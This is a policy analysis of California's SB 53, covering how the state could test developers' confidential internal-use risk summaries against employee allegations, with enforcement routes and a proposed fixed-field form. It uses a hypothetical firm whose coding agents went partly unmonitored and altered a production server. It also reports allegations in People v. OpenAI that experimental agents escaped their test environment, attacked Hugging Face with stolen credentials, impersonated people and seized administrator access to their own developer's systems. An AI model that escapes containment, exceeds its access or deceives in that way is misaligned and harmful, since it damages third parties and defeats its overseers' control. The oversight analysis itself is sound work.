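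Allegations are also not a random sample of what goes on inside a company. A drafter who knows that monitoring failed has a motive to be vague about monitoring, which would make summaries least specific where employees have most to report. But an employee who reads a precise sentence and knows it is false has a strong reason to call the Attorney General, and a vague sentence may not prompt anyone to call. The first effect is probably stronger because most employees never see the summary, so the central case may be somewhat too high.

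One employee's report usually contains several claims, which helps the state. If each claim has a 0.14 chance of a match, five independent claims have a 53 per cent chance of at least one. The claims are not fully independent, because all five are checked against the same summary, and a developer that is vague about one subject is likely to be vague about others.

### Which input matters most

A 10 per cent increase in any input raises the result by 10 per cent, so the inputs differ in importance only because some are more uncertain than others. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the other two stay at their central values.

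| Input changed | Range | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Coverage | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Correct period | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.18 |

Specificity matters most, and it is also the easiest input for someone with access to measure. If Brookings' estimate of five to eight covered companies is right and all of them file every three months, OES receives 20 to 32 summaries a year. Within a few weeks, two officials could score every summary separately with the four-part test, compare their results and settle the differences. They would then know the actual share of vague summaries for that year.

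It is less clear that OES could assign the work, because a general survey of quality may not count as a specific need to know. An official whose job was to check whether filings comply would have a better claim. Expertise seems less of an obstacle, since Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues, now works at OES. Publishing the result would be delicate with so few companies, since an average over five filers could reveal a lot about one of them. The text that AGORA reproduces bars OES from including anything in its annual incident report that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. A single percentage for all the summaries would be unlikely to compromise either.

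Outside verifiers could eventually provide a second reading. In a September order, Newsom asked whether state law should require external verification of developers' risk assessments, and set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that verification organisations must meet, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The verifiers may not be fully independent. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. That pressure would probably distort a verdict on a model's safety more than it would distort a count of the statements that have dates and thresholds.

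Whether a summary covers an allegation depends on what the employee alleges as well as what the developer files. The Attorney General's first annual report on employee reports, due in 2027, could help if it sorts them by subject, such as monitoring, access to model weights and unfiltered use. But the Act requires only anonymised and aggregated information, so the report may contain little more than a total. It would be easiest to collect evidence on whether summaries cover the period of the alleged events, since this requires only the developers' schedule letters, the dates the summaries arrived and the dates of the events employees reported.

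## What to do when the summary is vague or silent

The central estimate is that for about six in seven allegations, the developer's summary will contain no statement to test the allegation against. The state then has five options, listed here in the order a state lawyer would normally try them, because the early ones are cheap and can produce evidence for the later ones. If the one-year limit on penalties applies, the state may not have time to finish one before starting the next.

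### A written question from OES

OES can write to the developer and ask what a sentence means. SB 53 gives OES no power to demand an answer, but any answer would be a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so the false-statement rule would apply to it. A good question can therefore get OES a testable statement in place of a vague one. A false answer would also be a new violation with its own time limit.

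Larkfield's sentence "We monitor our coding agents and investigate unusual behaviour" is vague. OES could ask for the lowest share of coding agents that Larkfield monitored in any week of the quarter. The security engineer's evidence could disprove an answer of "100 per cent", and an answer of "67 per cent" would confirm the engineer's account. Asking whether the monitoring was adequate would only produce another vague answer.

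To avoid exposing the employee, OES could ask about every cluster for the whole quarter, or send the same questions to every developer that files.

Asking the developer fails if it declines to answer or replies in terms as general as the summary's. Its lawyers may well advise either response, since the Act does not penalise silence. A refusal gives the Attorney General a good reason to use compulsory powers, and the developer can't complain later that it wasn't asked, but a refusal doesn't show that the allegation is true.

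### A subpoena for the assessment

The Attorney General can demand the assessment behind the summary. This power matters most when the summary is vague, because the state then has nothing else from the company to compare with the employee's account.

The next step depends largely on what the company produces. If Larkfield hands over the safety team's assessment of 20 June, the state can charge Larkfield with leaving it out of the summary. If Larkfield replies that it had no assessment of L7 when an agent running the model changed a production server on 14 May, the state can look at what the company had promised to do before using the model.

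A subpoena won't produce the assessment if the company has deleted it, and it may take a long time to work if the company hands over little and argues about the rest. The state can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that takes time it may not have. It can also sue on what it already knows and seek the documents in the lawsuit, where a judge can penalise a party that withholds them. Bonta opened his investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month and sued in mid-November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Few state lawyers could sue that quickly over a confidential summary, because they would have no public attack to rely on.

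### A charge that the document was not compliant

When a summary contains almost nothing, the most direct charge is that the developer failed to transmit a "compliant document." The maximum penalty is the same as for a false statement, but the state does not have to prove that anything in the document was false or misleading, and the good-faith exception does not apply.

This approach works best when the summary omits a whole assessment. The state would need the assessment, its completion date and the summary, and would have to persuade the court that "any assessment" means every assessment. Larkfield could argue that the safety team's document was a working paper, so the state should look for signs that the company treated the document as final, such as an approval or a presentation to management.

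The charge is much weaker where the developer mentioned the assessment but summarised it in one uninformative sentence. The Act does not specify how much detail is enough, and courts are reluctant to punish a company without fair warning of what the rule required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings that broadcasters had violated indecency rules, because the regulator had not warned them that brief expletives and brief nudity could be indecent. A developer could similarly argue that OES never told it what a compliant summary looked like.

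OES can weaken that defence before any lawsuit. After receiving a thin summary, it could write to the developer, list what is missing and ask for it in the next filing. The letter would not bind the developer, since OES cannot add requirements to the Act by letter. But a developer that sent the same summary three months later would find it hard to claim that it didn't know what OES expected.

### A charge that the developer broke its framework

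The state can prove this charge without relying on the summary. It needs a definite promise in the version of the framework in force at the time, and evidence that the company broke that promise.

Suppose Larkfield had promised in its framework to assess every frontier model before giving it access to production systems. An agent running L7 changed a production server on 14 May, and the safety team finished assessing L7 on 20 June. Those dates would come close to proving a breach. Larkfield could still show that it had finished an earlier assessment in April, or that the agent got in through a flaw without being given access.

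Employees are well placed to support this charge, because they can read the framework and often know what happened. The charge fails where the company promised little about assessing internal use, and OpenAI and xAI both promised little. If an employee of either company reports that nobody assessed a model before staff began using it, the company may not have promised to do so. Developers can also reduce their exposure by promising less in the next version of the framework.

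### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The last option is to sue under laws that do not depend on SB 53. The UCL forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use an employee's allegation differently under each of these categories.

In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that the UCL borrows violations of other laws and makes them independently actionable. The state could therefore add a UCL claim to any of the SB 53 charges, but it would first have to prove the SB 53 violation, so the added claim would not help if the summary is too vague to prove one. The good-faith exception would probably also apply to a UCL claim based on SB 53's false-statement rule.

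A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public, so a document that only OES reads does not qualify. The state would have to find a similar assurance that the company had given publicly. If Larkfield had also written on its website that it monitored its coding agents, the state could sue over that statement and use the engineer's evidence against it.

Section 3480 of the Civil Code defines a public nuisance as one that affects a considerable number of people at the same time, and a court can order the defendant to remove it. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeal court upheld such an order against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. An employee's allegation fits this law poorly if nothing has left the company's systems. A two-week gap in monitoring may be dangerous, but Larkfield could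 reply that the gap had not yet interfered with anyone's property or safety.

| | SB 53 | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General only | Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers |
| Time limit | Possibly one year | Four years |
| Exception for honest and reasonable statements | Yes, for the false-statement rule | None of its own |

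It would take 400 UCL violations, at up to $2,500 each, to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A false summary might count as only one violation, because it goes to one office. The state could get to 400 more easily with a false public assurance, which can reach many thousands of customers, because courts may count more violations when more people receive the statement. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The UCL's four-year limit for filing suit may matter more to the state than the money, since employees often come forward late.

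### People v. OpenAI

The first large test of these claims against an AI developer began on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked the company for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General says hundreds of agents acted in coordination, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the number at about 700. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after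 the attack.

The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A summary with a precise entry on monitoring could have given the state that information before the attack, if OpenAI had counted testing as internal use.

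The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's agents broke into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. IBTimes UK dates the access to Australian government websites to June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to the state, swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. That incident is the hardest to leave out of an assessment of internal risk because both the agents and the target belonged to OpenAI.

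OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, NPR reports. These are cases that the company reported, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks, IBTimes UK points out, although Bonta made the number sound like a count of attacks when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some may have been minor. There are also no public dates or definition of losing control, so an analyst could not yet compare the number with a summary for a particular quarter. Still, the state got the number by asking the company directly, which gives some support for starting with a question.

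The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by giving public assurances that it ran its tests under strict control, with constant oversight and in environments strong enough to contain the models, when it was not following its own internal policies. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, an outline of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, reports that the state also treats the agents' own impersonation and use of stolen credentials as deceptive acts by OpenAI. If a court accepted that argument, the state could prove deception without showing that anyone at the company made a false statement. The argument is novel, and OpenAI is likely to reply that nobody there intended the agents to deceive anyone.

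The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. A month earlier, three dismissed employees had said publicly that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It is unclear whether the state's accusation refers to these three. Their dispute shows why an employee with evidence about a summary should be careful about copying that evidence, since the company may cite the copying as grounds for dismissal.

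The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by giving thin answers to the state's subpoenas. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the attacks.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to target one company for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by its agents. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. In September OpenAI had promised to lean towards disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. These replies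 answer the charge of secrecy in general terms, but they do not explain why OpenAI told the state there were more than 80 incidents and, according to the state, did not describe them all, though the company may explain that in court.

No court has ruled on any of this, and no later filing in the case is publicly known.

### What the lawsuit leaves out

Neither the caption nor the introduction to the complaint mentions SB 53. The introduction also omits OES and the internal-use summaries, and Vinyas lists no claim under the Act. The state could still rely on SB 53 within the UCL claim, as the law that makes a practice unlawful, without citing it in the caption.

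Politico reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is one likely reason the state chose other laws. It is a good explanation for why there is no charge of failing to report the incident. It does not fully explain why there is no false-statement charge, because a company can misdescribe how it manages catastrophic risk whether or not an incident has occurred. The good-faith exception may have deterred the state. The state might also not have seen OpenAI's summaries, or might not have wanted to use confidential documents in a public complaint. No public evidence shows which of these explanations is right.

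The UCL penalties would be small if the court counted incidents. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total would be much higher if the court counted the people who received misleading assurances. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

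The court orders the state is seeking may matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Vinyas finds the requested orders somewhat underspecified, and notes that some other states suing OpenAI have asked for incident disclosure requirements. An order or settlement that required OpenAI to report losses of control by date and type would give California far more information than subdivision (d) does. But it would bind only OpenAI, and it could take years unless the state obtained a preliminary order.

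Private groups have also used the UCL. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, asking the court to stop what they call unlawful practices in developing frontier AI. Private plaintiffs cannot collect UCL penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed an organisation to meet that test by showing that it had diverted resources to respond to the practice it was challenging. That ruling may help the nonprofits.

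Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites an amended registration statement in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An analyst could use such documents too. If a company warns investors of enormous harm but tells OES that the risk from its internal use of AI is low, the analyst can ask how it reconciles the two. The statements may be consistent, since an unlikely event can still cause enormous harm.

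### What a testable summary would contain

All five routes take longer than reading the answer in the summary. The simplest improvement would be a form with fixed fields. The table applies such a form to Larkfield's second-quarter summary.

| Field | What Larkfield would have to enter, if the engineer is right |
|---|---|
| Models in internal use, with versions and dates | L7, with the dates on which staff used each version |
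| Assessments finished in the period, with ratings | One on 20 June, rating evasion of control as moderate |
| Lowest weekly share of coding agents monitored | About 67 per cent, in June |
| Agents with write access to production systems | At least one, on 14 May |
| Accounts that can use a model without its safety filters | The total, and the number that Larkfield logs |

A developer with nothing to enter would have to write "none". That would remove the uncertainty over "any assessment", because an analyst could no longer mistake a missing assessment for a missing filing. The form should also state the last day it covers, so the developer can't later claim that an event came after the cut-off.

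Numbers help only if everyone counts the same thing, which was the problem with Georgia Tech's score. The form would have to define "agent" and "monitored," and officials would have to update those definitions as companies change how they use their models.

Companies could object that a form encourages box-ticking. A developer might raise its monitoring figure by logging every session without reading the logs. Any number the state asks for carries that risk, but a developer can also write a sentence that meets the requirement and tells the state little, as Larkfield did with "Risks from internal use remain low". The form could end with an open question asking for any other fact an official would need to avoid being misled by the entries. A developer that left out a known failure there would find it hard to argue later that it was only being brief.

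Detailed entries could also do harm if they were stolen or leaked. A list of agents with write access would help an attacker, and the existence of an unreleased model can be a trade secret. Most of the fields do not need names, though, so a developer could limit the damage by using labels such as "Model A" for a model and "System 3" for a server, and keeping the key that matches labels to names. OES would still receive the dates and percentages, and the Attorney General could subpoena the key if an allegation made it necessary.

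### Someone to sign, keep and correct it

Requiring a named executive to sign each summary would help prove what a company knew. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies have had to personally certify periodic reports. A similar rule for summaries would give the executive a reason to ask the security team whether the monitoring had worked before telling OES that it had. If the executive didn't ask, the state could argue that the statement was unreasonable.

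Requiring only a signature might make the summaries worse, because an executive who could be held personally responsible will prefer sentences that nobody can disprove. The form should therefore also have fixed fields. The executive could also collect signatures from junior staff and claim to have relied on them. That would be a fair defence if the staff had checked, and the state would at least know from their signatures whom to question.

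The developer should have to keep the assessment behind each summary. Five years would match the Act's rule for material redacted from published documents, and storage would cost almost nothing. The developer could also send OES a cryptographic hash of the assessment, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. The code would not reveal the contents, but OES could use it later to check that the company had produced the same document.

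A duty to correct errors would cover a developer that, like MORSECORP, learned of an error and left it on file. A deadline of 15 days after discovering a material error would match the one for incident reports. Companies might worry that a correction would be read as an admission of wrongdoing, so the law could treat a prompt correction as evidence of good faith. Limiting the duty to material errors would also spare OES from handling corrections of typos.

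An outside verifier could check entries that neither OES nor an employee can see, for example by sampling the logs behind a monitoring figure. It could work inside the company and send OES only its conclusion, so sensitive records could stay there. Verification would be less useful for a rating of "low", since the verifier might only be adding another opinion. The verifier must also be willing to report bad news about the company that pays it.

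OES has few staff for this work, but it would have few summaries to read. If eight developers filed every three months and two officials each spent two days on every summary, the work would take 128 working days a year, a little over half of one person's time. Investigating the problems they found would take longer.

### What California, New York and Illinois are proposing

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state's 18 November report responding to Newsom's September order, proposes independent verification that would start during training. Verification would therefore cover internal models, including those a company never releases, and avoid much of the argument over whether a test counts as use. The report's proposals for emergency shutdowns and safety standards could also affect internal models, but they concern what a company does with a model rather than what it tells OES.

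Press accounts of the report do not mention a form, a signatory or a correction duty for the summaries. The state may regard verification as a substitute, and strong verification would make the summaries less important. But verification would take longer to set up, because the state would have to license verifiers and agree on what they test, whereas OES could publish a voluntary form without new legislation.

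OpenAI's proposal, made in August, also concerns models before release. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. OpenAI wants monitoring of models in training or evaluation, and stronger protection against models that circumvent a company's internal security controls. But it defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring would not count unless it also threatened someone else's data.

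The Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues recommends that California strengthen the system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. This concern is almost entirely about internal use, because a company would automate its own research before it sold anything. Since contributing to the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, both of which the law affects.

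Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's usual 15 days, though faster incident reports would not make a summary more specific. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which could help when a summary is vague. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its officials are used to questioning companies about their filings. California's OES has had little reason to do this.

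With three states involved, a developer could have to describe the same internal risks to several offices. If the states could share these descriptions, an analyst could test any differences between them, even where the local summary was vague. Companies also have a reason to support a common form, since they would prefer to answer one set of questions. California would do well to agree on definitions with the other two states before any of them makes a form compulsory.

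California would have to pass legislation to bind developers to fixed fields, a retention rule and a duty to correct errors. The Legislature's new two-year session opens on 7 December 2026, and Bauer-Kahan has promised a package of AI bills. No publicly known bill would change what an internal-use summary must contain.
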